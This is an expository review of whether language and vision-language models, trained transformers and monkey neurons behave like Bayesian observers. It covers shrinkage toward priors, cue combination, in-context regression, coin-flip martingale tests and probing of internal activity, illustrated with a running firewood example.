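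A longer history should not necessarily raise the prior weight much. Suppose the firewood worker knows how much log lengths vary but has to estimate their mean from the logs seen so far. Going from 10 remembered logs to 20 reduces the variance of the worker's prior for the next log from 110 to 105. This raises the prior weight only from 0.185 to 0.192, a change that a fit could easily miss. A language model that tends to repeat earlier answers might show a larger increase, because the longer prompt contains more answers to repeat.

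Ma and colleagues argue for scoring the direction of a model's adjustment rather than its size because the right size differs between models. A very accurate model needs only a small adjustment when an image gets blurrier. That is a fair point, but researchers could also predict the size by measuring each model's noise. In the woodpile example, doubling the noise should raise the prior weight from 0.2 to 0.5, but the score treats a rise to 0.21 as equally good.

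They emphasise that their analysis is behavioural, and that explaining how the models produce this behaviour would take further work. The score therefore measures whether behaviour changes in a Bayes-consistent direction. It doesn't test whether the steps of the computation include Bayes' rule, as Xue and Rahnev propose they do in people.

### Combining text and images

BayesBench also tests how well models combine two sources of information about the same quantity, which psychologists call cues. Suppose the firewood worker judges a log by eye, with a noise of 5 cm, and by running a hand along it, with a noise of 10 cm. If the errors are independent, the most precise unbiased average weights each cue by the inverse of its variance:

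weight of sight = (1/5²) / (1/5² + 1/10²) = 0.8

If the log looks 72 cm long and feels 62 cm long, the best estimate is 70 cm. The combined noise is about 4.5 cm, lower than for either cue alone. Ernst (2006) notes that having two cues also helps when one is missing or degraded, because the other can replace it. Combining two cues uses the same algebra as combining a cue with a prior, which acts like an extra cue that gives 50 cm for every log.

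Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, found that people who see and touch an object give the two senses close to the statistically optimal weights. The usual test measures how precise people are with each cue alone, then uses those measurements to predict how much weight they will give each cue and how precise they will be when they have both.

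Shrinkage makes the test harder because it reduces the scatter of people's answers without making their senses more precise. In the woodpile, answers based on sight have a slope of 0.8 and scatter by 4 cm, while answers based on touch have a slope of 0.5 and scatter by 5 cm. A researcher who used this scatter as the noise would predict a weight of 0.61 for sight. *Central tendency biases must be accounted for* (Aston, Negen and colleagues, 2021) recommends dividing the variance around the regression line by the squared slope. The corrected variances are 16/0.64 = 25 for sight and 25/0.25 = 100 for touch, which give the correct weight of 0.8.

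In simulations, the uncorrected method could hardly detect that people were combining cues once the pull toward the centre exceeded 30%. A reanalysis covered 68 children aged 7 to 10 who located sounds, visual targets or both together. The slopes were 0.78 for sounds, 0.72 for visual targets and 0.88 for both, so the children shrank their estimates less when they had more information. Correcting for the pull raised the share of children whose precision improved with two cues from 60% to 82%. The correction also magnifies any error in making the response, so it doesn't recover sensory noise perfectly.

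Ma and colleagues compared each model's error when given both text and images with the error of two weighted combinations of its text-only and image-only answers. The simpler combination sets its weights from the variance of each set of answers. If that variance is calculated across all the stimuli, shrinkage can reverse the weights. Across the whole woodpile, answers based on touch have a variance of 50 and those based on sight have a variance of 80, so sight would get a weight of only 0.38. The other combination first corrects each set of answers against the true values and allows for correlated errors. It gives sight the correct weight of 0.8 in the woodpile.

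GPT-5 Mini's maze estimates show a failure to combine that doesn't depend on such details. On a scale where always answering with the middle of the range gives an error of 1, its error was 0.01 from text and 0.2 from images. The best weight for the image is therefore

(1/0.2²) / (1/0.01² + 1/0.2²) = 25/10,025 ≈ 0.0025

The model should, in effect, ignore the image, but its answers with both inputs were less accurate than they would be if it did, which indicates that the image still influenced them. Even an image weight of 0.1 would raise the error from 0.01 to about 0.022 if the errors were independent.

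We can't tell from this result how the image had this effect. GPT-5 Mini may have blended the two estimates on every trial, or it may have worked out the distance from the text on most trials and from the image on others. A Bayesian who wrongly trusted the image would also do badly. Still, Ma and colleagues have good reason to warn that tests of accuracy alone can miss this kind of weakness, since GPT-5 Mini was one of the most accurate models.

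Llama-4 Maverick did better when given both inputs together than the weighted combination of its answers to each input alone. It also had the highest overall BayesBench score, which averages accuracy, efficiency in combining cues, and Bayesian consistency. Ma and colleagues suggest that it combines cues non-linearly. In support, they found that a random forest, a machine-learning method that can fit non-linear relationships, predicted its answers to the paired inputs better than weighted averages did.

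A simple Bayesian can also beat these averages using only linear operations. In the woodpile example, a worker who combines sight, touch and the prior in one step has a mean squared error of 16.7. Averaging the worker's separate answers from sight and touch gives at best 18, because each answer has already shrunk toward 50 cm, which leaves the average too close to 50 cm. Removing the shrinkage from both answers before averaging gives 20, because this discards the prior.

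The random forest's better fit has the same problem. Written in terms of the two separate answers, the one-step Bayesian estimate is

0.833 × sight answer + 0.333 × touch answer − 8.33

This rule is linear, but its weights add up to 1.17. BayesBench's linear rules can't reproduce it because their weights must add up to 1, while a random forest can approximate it. A linear rule with unrestricted weights and a constant would be a fairer comparison. Until Llama-4 Maverick's answers outperform that rule too, the model's result is good evidence that it combines information effectively, but not that it does so non-linearly.

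### Newer models and conflicting cues

Two studies from autumn 2026 examine cue combination more closely, using some newer models. They give a model cues that disagree and measure how far its answer moves toward each, rather than measuring the Bayesian Consistency Score again.

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked six models to locate a marker on a ruled line. An image showed the marker as a blob with varying amounts of blur, and a sentence gave its position either exactly or as an interval. Each cue had six levels of precision, which made 36 combinations, and on most trials the cues disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10 of the line's length. For each combination, they used the model's own errors with the image alone to calculate the weight an ideal observer would give the image.

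In all six models, the image weight rose when the ideal weight did, but by too little. The increase was 82% of the ideal one for Qwen3-VL-32B, 69% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and only 11% for Phi-4-multimodal, with the other three in between. A score that counted only the direction of the change would hardly distinguish these models.

The results also depended on the choice of ideal observer. A sentence that places the marker between 0.4 and 0.5 rules out every position outside that interval and fits every position inside it equally well. If the ideal observer instead treats the sentence as a bell curve, Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both appear to achieve 99% of the ideal increase.

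The individual answers were less Bayesian than the averages. Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of answers exactly matched the midpoint of the interval given in the sentence. Xie and Alanwar point out that an average image weight of 0.3 often means that a model copied the text on most trials and used the image on the rest. This resembles the switching observer model that Laquitaine and Gardner proposed for people, which also produces averages that look Bayesian.

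The standard prompt told the models to combine the sources, but this instruction doesn't explain the whole pattern. Five models also ran without it, and the weight they gave the image still rose with the ideal weight. Without the ruler in the image, positions were much harder to judge, and five models gave the image almost no weight even though it still contained some useful information.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found more support for combination, using questions with distinct answers instead of magnitudes. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash on 2,765 conflicts between text and image, such as a passage describing a grey sky paired with a photograph of a blue one. They degraded the text by replacing words at random and the images by blurring them.

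Their model works with log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable the text's answer is than the image's. For independent evidence, Bayes' rule says that log-odds add:

log-odds with both = prior + text evidence + image evidence

The researchers measured the prior by asking the question without evidence, and measured each kind of evidence by how much it shifted the log-odds on its own. To allow for bias, they multiplied the text evidence by one fitted weight and the image evidence by another. For example, if the prior is neutral, the text contributes 3, the image contributes −2 and both weights are 1, the total log-odds are 1, so the answer the text supports has a probability of 73%. If the text's weight is 0.6 and the image's is still 1, the total is −0.2 and the probability falls to 45%.

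Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted new cases where both were. The predictions accounted for 80% to 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows whichever source gives the more confident answer accounted for 22 to 35 percentage points less. Weights fitted on random words and blur also worked almost as well as newly fitted ones when the researchers covered parts of the image and made the text less relevant. This is a more demanding test than checking the direction of a change, because it requires predicting amounts in conditions that weren't used for fitting.

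The weights also help explain why some earlier studies found that models rely too much on text. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave image evidence more weight than text evidence. But the text usually stated its answer outright, so it supplied stronger evidence, which can be enough to make a model follow it.

Barua and colleagues do not claim that the models are optimal. Bayes' rule with correctly judged evidence would need no fitted weights, but leaving them out lowered the explained variance by 14 to 32 percentage points. In Qwen3.5-4B, the prior also counted for only about half to two-thirds as much as Bayes' rule requires. Barua and colleagues rejected a rule that always follows the more confident source, but they did not test one that picks a source at random with probabilities that depend on reliability, so their study doesn't rule out a switching observer. They also measured the probabilities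 of two given answers, whereas Xie and Alanwar looked at the numbers that models produced, where copying is easier to see.

### Estimates with very good or very poor evidence

Some 2026 studies with other aims also report slopes or biases that bear on shrinkage. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested counting by asking models to mark the position of every dot in an image. In some images, each dot was slightly displaced from the centre of its cell in a regular grid. A model that relied on the grid would put its marks too near the centres, which would lower the slope relating the marks' displacements to the dots' displacements.

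Gemini 3.7 Flash had a slope of 1.00 and typically missed a dot by less than one pixel, so any effect of a prior would be too small to detect. GPT-5 mini had slopes of 0.90 and 0.82 with two ways of answering, which looks like mild shrinkage. However, it typically missed by 35 to 40 pixels, while the dots were typically only about 14 pixels from their cell centres. By the Gaussian formula, an observer who knew the grid and had this much noise in locating each dot should have a slope of roughly 0.1. GPT-5 mini therefore seems to have made little use of the grid, unless most of its error came from shifting all the dots in an image together.

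Shrinkage also appears when a model has no recent trials to learn a range from. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that few people know exactly. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. The models may have learned a prior over the sizes of things in training, but any system trained to reduce its errors would show the same trend if its knowledge were imperfect. The trend accounted for a median of only 17% of the error that the models shared, so most of that error had other causes.

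For durations, researchers must first establish that a model has any evidence about time. Abbood, Fu and Collier (2026), in *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, slowed down well-known melodies until they became unrecognisable. Most of the 21 models could not recognise the melodies without labelled examples in the prompt. With examples, seven recognised them reliably, but the speed at which they did best shifted with the speed of the examples. Context therefore had a strong effect on recognition, but this result gives no estimate of a prior weight.

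Models seem to have even less evidence about how long their own answers take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for responses that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for responses that had taken 19. OLMo3-7B was close on average, estimating 30 seconds for responses that had taken 27, but its estimates did not correlate with the actual times across tasks. A Bayesian estimator with no evidence would also give estimates unrelated to the actual times. But if its prior came from experience of its own responses, it would be right on average, whereas GPT-4o's estimate was about five times the actual time.

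## Do a trained network's predictions match the exact posterior?

If an experimenter generates a task's data from a known prior with known noise, they can calculate the exact posterior for every case and compare each of the network's predictions with the correct value. This is a much stronger test than checking the slope, which condenses thousands of predictions into one number. For example, the system that could only fit straight lines to logs of 40 and 60 cm had the expected slope, but this test would expose it because many of its answers were far from the posterior mean. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) also uses tasks with so many possible hypotheses that a network cannot simply memorise the answers.

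Most of this research concerns in-context learning, in which a network adapts to examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that this is a form of Bayesian inference. On their account, a network learns a prior over tasks from its training text. The examples in a prompt then shift probability toward the tasks that fit them, and the network's output follows from the resulting posterior. Nobody can compute that posterior for ordinary text, so researchers have tested the idea on small artificial tasks.

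### Linear regression in a prompt

In the most popular of these tasks, each prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. With a single input, the pairs follow y = w·x + noise, where the coefficient w changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the experimenter draws w from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ². The posterior mean of w is then

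ŵ = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + σ²/τ²)

This is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ², which matches a Gaussian prior. The penalty multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient by Σxᵢ²/(Σxᵢ² + σ²/τ²). If the penalty is 0.25, this factor is 0.8 for a prompt with one example at x = 1 and 0.94 for a prompt with one example at x = 2. Quadrupling the noise variance lowers these factors to 0.5 and 0.8. Because the correct factor depends on the inputs and the noise, a network that always shrinks by the same fraction won't match the exact posterior.

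In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained transformers on this task with eight coefficients and up to 40 examples per prompt. They compared the networks' predictions with those of several textbook methods, including nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent (nudging the coefficients in the direction that reduces the error) and ridge regression with various penalties. When they varied σ² and τ², the ridge penalty that best matched the network's predictions also changed, and it was always the Bayesian one.

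Without noise, the penalty should be zero, and the largest networks closely matched least squares. When a prompt had fewer than eight examples, many sets of coefficients fitted it perfectly. The network's predictions agreed with the set whose coefficients were smallest overall, which a Bayesian with a prior centred on zero would also choose.

Smaller networks behaved differently on the same noiseless data. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression with a penalty, and a single layer came closest to one step of gradient descent, though not very close. The exact posterior implies no penalty here, so the extra shrinkage must have come from the networks' limited capacity. An experimenter who looked only for shrinkage would have found more of it in the networks that were further from the Bayesian answer.

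### Which prior does training produce?

Akyürek and colleagues trained their networks with new coefficients in every prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed list of coefficient sets from the bell curve and reused them throughout training. This gives two Bayesian answers to compare with the network's predictions. The memorising estimator, whose prior covers only the sets on the list, averages those sets, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. Ridge regression uses the whole bell curve as its prior.

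Ridge regression and the memorising estimator can disagree sharply. Suppose the list contains only the coefficients −1 and 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt has one example, x = 1 and y = 0.6. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The example is about 120 times as likely under a coefficient of 1 as under −1, so the memorising estimator gives 0.98. If the true coefficient is 0.5, ridge regression will approach it as examples are added, but the memorising estimator will approach 1.

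With up to about 64 sets on the list, the networks performed like the memorising estimator and did poorly on new coefficients. As the list grew, they moved toward ridge regression much faster than the memorising estimator did. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 sets, more training on the same list made a network more like the memorising estimator. Above it, more training made the network more like ridge regression, even though the memorising estimator would have had a lower error on the training tasks.

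Raventós and colleagues call the second behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the best answer for the training distribution. But it still matches the predictions of a Bayesian whose prior is the bell curve that the list came from. So knowing all of a network's training data isn't enough to predict which prior its behaviour will match. The outcome also depended on the network's size and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, which lowered the threshold. A general preference for ridge-like rules can't fully explain these results. When the coefficients came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a bell curve, networks trained on enough of them learned the best estimator for that distribution instead.

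Later experiments found good matches in other tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) identifies the same memorising and generalising predictors in a classification task and an urn-drawing task. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), each prompt came from one of several families of tasks, and the exact answer is an average over the families, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The network's predictions stayed close to that average, and after a few examples they were nearly as good as those of an observer who knew the family from the start.

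These comparisons all concern single predictions or their average error. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises work by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers to sample from a whole posterior. The samples often matched those from slower standard methods known to be accurate, even for datasets unlike those in training.

*Universal priors* (2026) reports that the network's estimates lay very near those of the exact Bayesian estimator on inputs like those in training. On longer inputs, the estimates better matched a modified posterior, which raises the likelihood to some power α before multiplying it by the prior. If the firewood worker did this with α = 0.5, each glance would count as if its noise variance were 50 instead of 25, and its weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. A system that applied Bayes' rule correctly would have an α of 1 at any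 input length, but a network that has learned a mapping for particular lengths might not.

### Coin flips in language models

Ordinary language models were not trained on tasks with a known prior, but researchers can give them evidence simple enough for an exact calculation. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They took the probabilities that small open models gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to 1.

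Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads on average across 50 wordings of the prompt. Stating the coin's probability of heads in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction training, which generally kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Actual flips had a larger effect. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. An exact Bayesian with a flat prior who saw 20 heads in 100 flips would put the chance of heads at 21/102, or 20.6%.

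To study the updates one by one, Gupta and colleagues made sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. For a coin with a fixed bias, a Bayesian with a Beta prior needs only two running counts, α for heads and β for tails, which start at values set by the prior. The estimated probability of heads is α/(α + β). The researchers added a discount factor γ, which multiplies both counts before each new flip is added. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. When γ is below 1, older flips count for less, and after many flips the total count settles at 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recent flips that influence the estimate.

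| Model | Best-fitting γ | Flips remembered, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

The discounted rule fitted some sequences almost perfectly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most of their errors come from poor priors. That seems too generous for half of the models in the table. After 38 heads in 50 flips, a Bayesian with a flat prior estimates 0.75, and one more tail lowers this to 0.74. With Gemma-2-2B's discount factor, the same tail would lower an estimate of 0.75 to 0.37. Discounting old flips makes sense if the coin might change, but this coin changed only once in 100 flips, so Gemma-2-2B's memory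 of two flips is far too short.

Once the total count has settled, the discounted rule is also identical to Thurley's running reference, with a weight of 1 − γ on the latest flip and γ on the previous estimate. The fit therefore doesn't favour Bayesian updating over a simple moving average.

### Can equal shrinkage hide incoherence?

The comparison with a coin's exact posterior depends on the prior that the researcher assumes. Another test, which needs no assumed prior, checks whether the network's expected next prediction equals its current one. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A Bayesian's predictions must have this property, because a Bayesian who expected the next flip to raise their estimate on average should already have raised it.

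Suppose two systems have seen 7 heads in 10 flips. The first is a Bayesian with a Beta(5,5) prior, which acts like ten earlier flips with five heads, so it predicts heads with probability (7 + 5)/(10 + 10) = 0.6. The second always averages the observed frequency with 0.5, so it also predicts (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. Both have shrunk the observed frequency halfway toward 0.5. Now suppose each system updates on another flip, which comes up heads with the probability that system just predicted.

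| System | Prediction now | After heads | After tails | Expected next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5,5) prior | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
| Average with 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

For the averaging rule, the last column is 0.6 × 0.614 + 0.4 × 0.568 = 0.595. Its prediction drifts toward 0.5 although it has received no new information, only flips generated from its own predictions. After 100 such flips, its expected prediction falls to about 0.53, while the Bayesian's is still 0.6.

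The drift would be reasonable for someone who thought the coin was gradually becoming fairer. It is incoherent only if the coin stays the same and the order of the flips doesn't matter, which statisticians call exchangeability. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a system's probabilities for infinite sequences of flips don't depend on their order, its predictions are those of a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias.

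In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the martingale test to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave a model 50 coin flips, had it generate more, and checked whether the average drifted as it generated them. They compared any drift with that in samples from an actual Bayesian model. Over 25 generated flips, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common over 100 generated flips.

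The models did worse in the other experiments. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues also checked uncertainty by measuring how much the generated sequences differed from one another. This spread should narrow at a known rate as the prompt gets longer, but it narrowed too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

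Falck and colleagues' conclusion is well supported for exact Bayesian inference about exchangeable data, but it is less clear how far the models were from it. The researchers point out that small failures build up over long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of failing at each flip, it has a 22% chance of failing at least once within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. A model could therefore respond sensibly to real data and still be poor at simulating a long run of flips. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly treats language models as only approximately Bayesian over long generations, and tries to filter out sequences that violate the assumption.

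Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply to the related objection that language models often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order. They argue that researchers should measure the cost of such violations instead of treating each one as a refutation. The cost is the extra log loss, the penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens. If the exact posterior gives heads 0.6 and some ordering leads a model to say 0.55, the expected extra loss is

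0.6·log(0.6/0.55) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.005

which is tiny next to the Bayesian's own expected loss of 0.67. Chlon and colleagues also found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw observed frequencies, especially where the raw frequencies are extreme. But any rule that shrinks would pass that comparison. After a single head, the raw frequency says that heads is certain, a Bayesian with a flat prior says 0.67, and the averaging rule says 0.75. A low cost tells us that a model predicts well, and the averaging rule can predict well too.

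### What the martingale test misses

A system can also pass the martingale test without doing Bayesian inference about a coin with a fixed bias. For example, Gupta and colleagues' discounted rule, with starting counts of 1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, first predicts a 0.5 probability of heads. It moves to 0.75 after a head or 0.25 after a tail, so its expected next prediction is still 0.5. At every later step, too, the expected next prediction equals the current one. But the rule predicts 0.375 after a head and then a tail, and 0.625 after a tail and then a head. A Bayesian who thinks the order is irrelevant would predict 0.5 both times, so a researcher should check whether shuffling the examples changes the predictions, as well as checking for drift.

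Long continuations provide a further check. When a Bayesian predictor generates a very long sequence of coin flips, the share of heads is a random draw from its beliefs about the coin's bias. The distribution of these shares across many sequences generated from an empty prompt therefore reveals the prior, without relying on shrinkage. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses this approach to infer a trained network's implied beliefs from its predictions alone.

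The two non-Bayesian rules give odd results here. In the averaging rule's sequences, the fraction of heads always settles at one half, as if the coin were known to be fair, even though 10 flips moved the rule's prediction to 0.6. The discounted rule's sequences always end in an unbroken run of heads or tails, as if the coin had two identical sides.

These tests work only if a system can generate its own data. A network that outputs only an estimate of length can't supply the next reading. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) studies a type of transformer that chooses actions from a record of past actions and rewards. The martingale test doesn't apply directly to this transformer, so the paper builds two variants that can generate their own continuations. For a coin, a researcher with access to the model's probabilities doesn't need to sample. They can calculate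 the expected next prediction exactly by averaging the model's predictions after a head and after a tail, weighted by the probability the model gives each outcome.

### Testing how people's beliefs change

Researchers can't ask people to report their beliefs after thousands of imaginary events, so they have to average over real ones. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test for people who repeatedly state the probability of an event, such as an election result. It compares how much the stated probabilities move with how much uncertainty they remove. If π is a person's current probability and π′ the next one, then

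movement = (π′ − π)²

uncertainty reduction = π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)

Movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2π − 1)(π − π′). For a Bayesian, the average of π′ is π, so movement must equal uncertainty reduction on average.

For example, suppose someone watches two fair coin flips and reports the probability that both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%. If the first flip is a tail, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first flip is a head, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

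Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft applies the test to more than 3,000 forecasters, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Either neglecting the prior or overreacting to news would produce this excess, while giving the prior too much weight would produce too little movement. A baseball prediction algorithm's forecasts moved slightly too little. In a large betting market, movement in the odds nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations.

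The test detects only a tendency to move toward or away from 50%. If someone always starts at 50% and always moves to 75%, the factor 2π − 1 is zero and the test finds nothing wrong. The test also needs a measure of uncertainty as well as the estimates. A person might revise the expected length of a log from 30 to 70 cm and back many times, and we couldn't call that excessive without knowing how uncertain the person was. With a measure of uncertainty, we can again compare movement with the reduction in uncertainty. In the woodpile, a glance moves the worker's estimate away from 50 by a mean square of 80, which equals the fall in the variance of the worker's beliefs from 100 to 20.

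*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a similar measure to language models, regressing the change in a model's stated probability on its initial value. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which suggests that the model is entrenching its initial estimate. Regression to the mean can mask mild entrenchment. If random error makes up a tenth of the variance in the initial probabilities, a model with no entrenchment will have a slope of −0.1 rather than zero.

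Stated probabilities may also differ from whatever guides a system's choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a check for this. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of having a disease but recommends treatment for only half of them. If 80% of the patients it would treat turn out to be ill, compared with 60% of the rest, its choices contain information that the stated 70% leaves out. A prior inferred from the model's stated probabilities would then predict its decisions poorly.

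### What can a sequence of beliefs refute?

A Bayesian expects their own beliefs to follow a martingale. In real data, the beliefs will do so only if the Bayesian is right about how often each kind of evidence turns up. The forecasters' excess movement is therefore evidence against their being Bayesians with an accurate model of the world, though they could still have been Bayesians with an inaccurate one.

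Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, finds that almost nothing remains testable if we drop the assumption of a correct prior and see only a person's choices, not the evidence behind them. This holds even if the choices fully reveal the person's beliefs and even if we observe many identical people. For example, a forecaster whose probability goes from 50% to 90% every time could still be Bayesian. They could expect good and bad news equally often, with bad news lowering the probability to 10%, but only ever receive good news. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that "Bayesian updating itself is not testable" from finite records of choices.

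*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) gives a sufficient condition for a set of beliefs to be consistent with Bayes' rule. The prior must be a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. In the example, 50% is an equal mixture of 90% and 10%. When there are finitely many possibilities and the prior rules none of them out, the condition excludes essentially nothing. It does exclude some beliefs about unbounded quantities. For example, if the worker's prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the posterior after every glance is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 cm, no model of the evidence can make these beliefs Bayesian. Far enough from the mean, the wider curve exceeds any fixed multiple of the narrower one, so the prior can't be a mixture that includes the posterior.

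Experiments on networks avoid much of this problem. The researcher writes the prompt, so they know the evidence, can test what the network would predict from different evidence, and can average over the network's own predictions instead of real events. A drift in that average can't be due to chance, but it could still reflect a belief that the coin changes over time, which is why the discount factors in the coin-flip study are hard to interpret.

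### What an exact match leaves open

A network could pass every test, matching the exact posterior at every point, never drifting and ignoring the order of the examples, by learning a direct mapping from counts to predictions, which would be amortised inference. A child could do the same for the coin by adding 5 to the number of heads, adding 10 to the number of flips, and dividing the first sum by the second. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that some prior produces this rule's predictions, in this case Beta(5,5), but the child could follow the rule without knowing about the prior.

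A transformer can also compute the same answer from the examples in several ways. Akyürek and colleagues proved that it can run gradient descent on the ridge regression problem or update the exact solution one example at a time. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, extend the gradient descent construction to full predictive distributions, including their variance. None of these procedures needs to represent a prior and a likelihood separately and multiply them. Given enough steps, gradient descent makes the same predictions as the exact update, so comparing final predictions cannot distinguish the two.

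## Can Bayesian inference be found inside a system?

A researcher who can record what happens inside a system may be able to tell apart two methods that give the same answers, such as gradient descent and an exact update, because their intermediate values differ.

Suppose a network judges logs as well as the firewood worker does. To find Bayesian inference in it, a researcher would look for activity that encodes the prior, the evidence or the posterior. They would also have to show that the network uses this activity to produce its answers, and that changing the activity shifts the answers by the amount Bayes' rule predicts. For example, if they lower the internal prior mean from 50 to 40 cm, the average answer for every log should drop by 2 cm in good light and by 5 cm at dusk.

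### Reading activity and changing it

At any moment, a neural network's activity is a list of numbers, one for each of its units. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts some quantity. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many cases, records the activity and chooses the weights by regression. If the sum also predicts the quantity in new cases, the quantity is decodable.

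A successful probe can be weak evidence of Bayesian inference. In good light, a probe would perfectly recover the posterior mean, 0.8x + 10, from a network that has no prior and just passes along the gauge reading x. Probes are more informative when the posterior is a complicated function of the input and when researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. Even then, the network may not use the information the probe finds. For example, a network that estimates length may still encode the colour of the bark in its last layer, even though its estimate doesn't depend on colour.

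To find out whether a network uses a decodable quantity, researchers intervene on the activity and observe the output. If h is the list of activities and u is the direction the probe found, scaled to length 1, then

new activity = h − (h·u)u

deletes whatever the network encodes along that direction. Researchers can also add a multiple of u, or copy activity from one run into another (activation patching). Almost any disturbance can make a network worse, so a fair test repeats the operation on random directions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses this control when it deletes the directions that encode how deeply brackets are nested.

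*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) shows why the intervention matters. Probes were informative in two image-and-text models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening on a single direction in Chameleon-7B had a selective effect of 33 percentage points. In the part of BAGEL that handles understanding, intervening on one direction had no selective effect, and neither did intervening on a set of 16. According to the paper, this is because the information in BAGEL is entangled with the model's general abilities.

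### Neurons that add up evidence

Neuroscientists looked for Bayesian quantities in brains well before anyone looked for them in transformers. In *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons* (Yang and Shadlen, 2007), two monkeys saw four shapes, one after another, then looked at a red or a green target for a possible reward. Each of the ten possible shapes had a fixed weight, and the weights of the four shapes shown added up to the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the red target would be rewarded. For example, weights of 0.9, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.7 add up to 0.4, giving odds of about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 72%. The weights act much like log likelihood ratios, so adding them follows Bayes' rule.

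Yang and Shadlen recorded 64 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region that helps plan eye movements. Each neuron responds when the animal plans to look at a particular place. Its firing rate tended to rise linearly with the log likelihood ratio in favour of the target there. After the second, third and fourth shapes, each tenfold increase in the odds added about 2.5 spikes per second on average.

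Responses to particular shapes alone cannot explain the neurons' firing. The red and green targets swapped places at random, so the same shapes sometimes favoured the target a neuron responded to and sometimes counted against it. The relation between firing rates and the evidence also remained after Yang and Shadlen removed the effect of the monkey's eventual choice. Neurons that switched between a high and a low rate could also have produced an average that followed the evidence, much as a switching observer's average answers look Bayesian. But their rates should then have varied most from trial to trial when the evidence was middling, and the recorded rates did not vary enough for this explanation to work.

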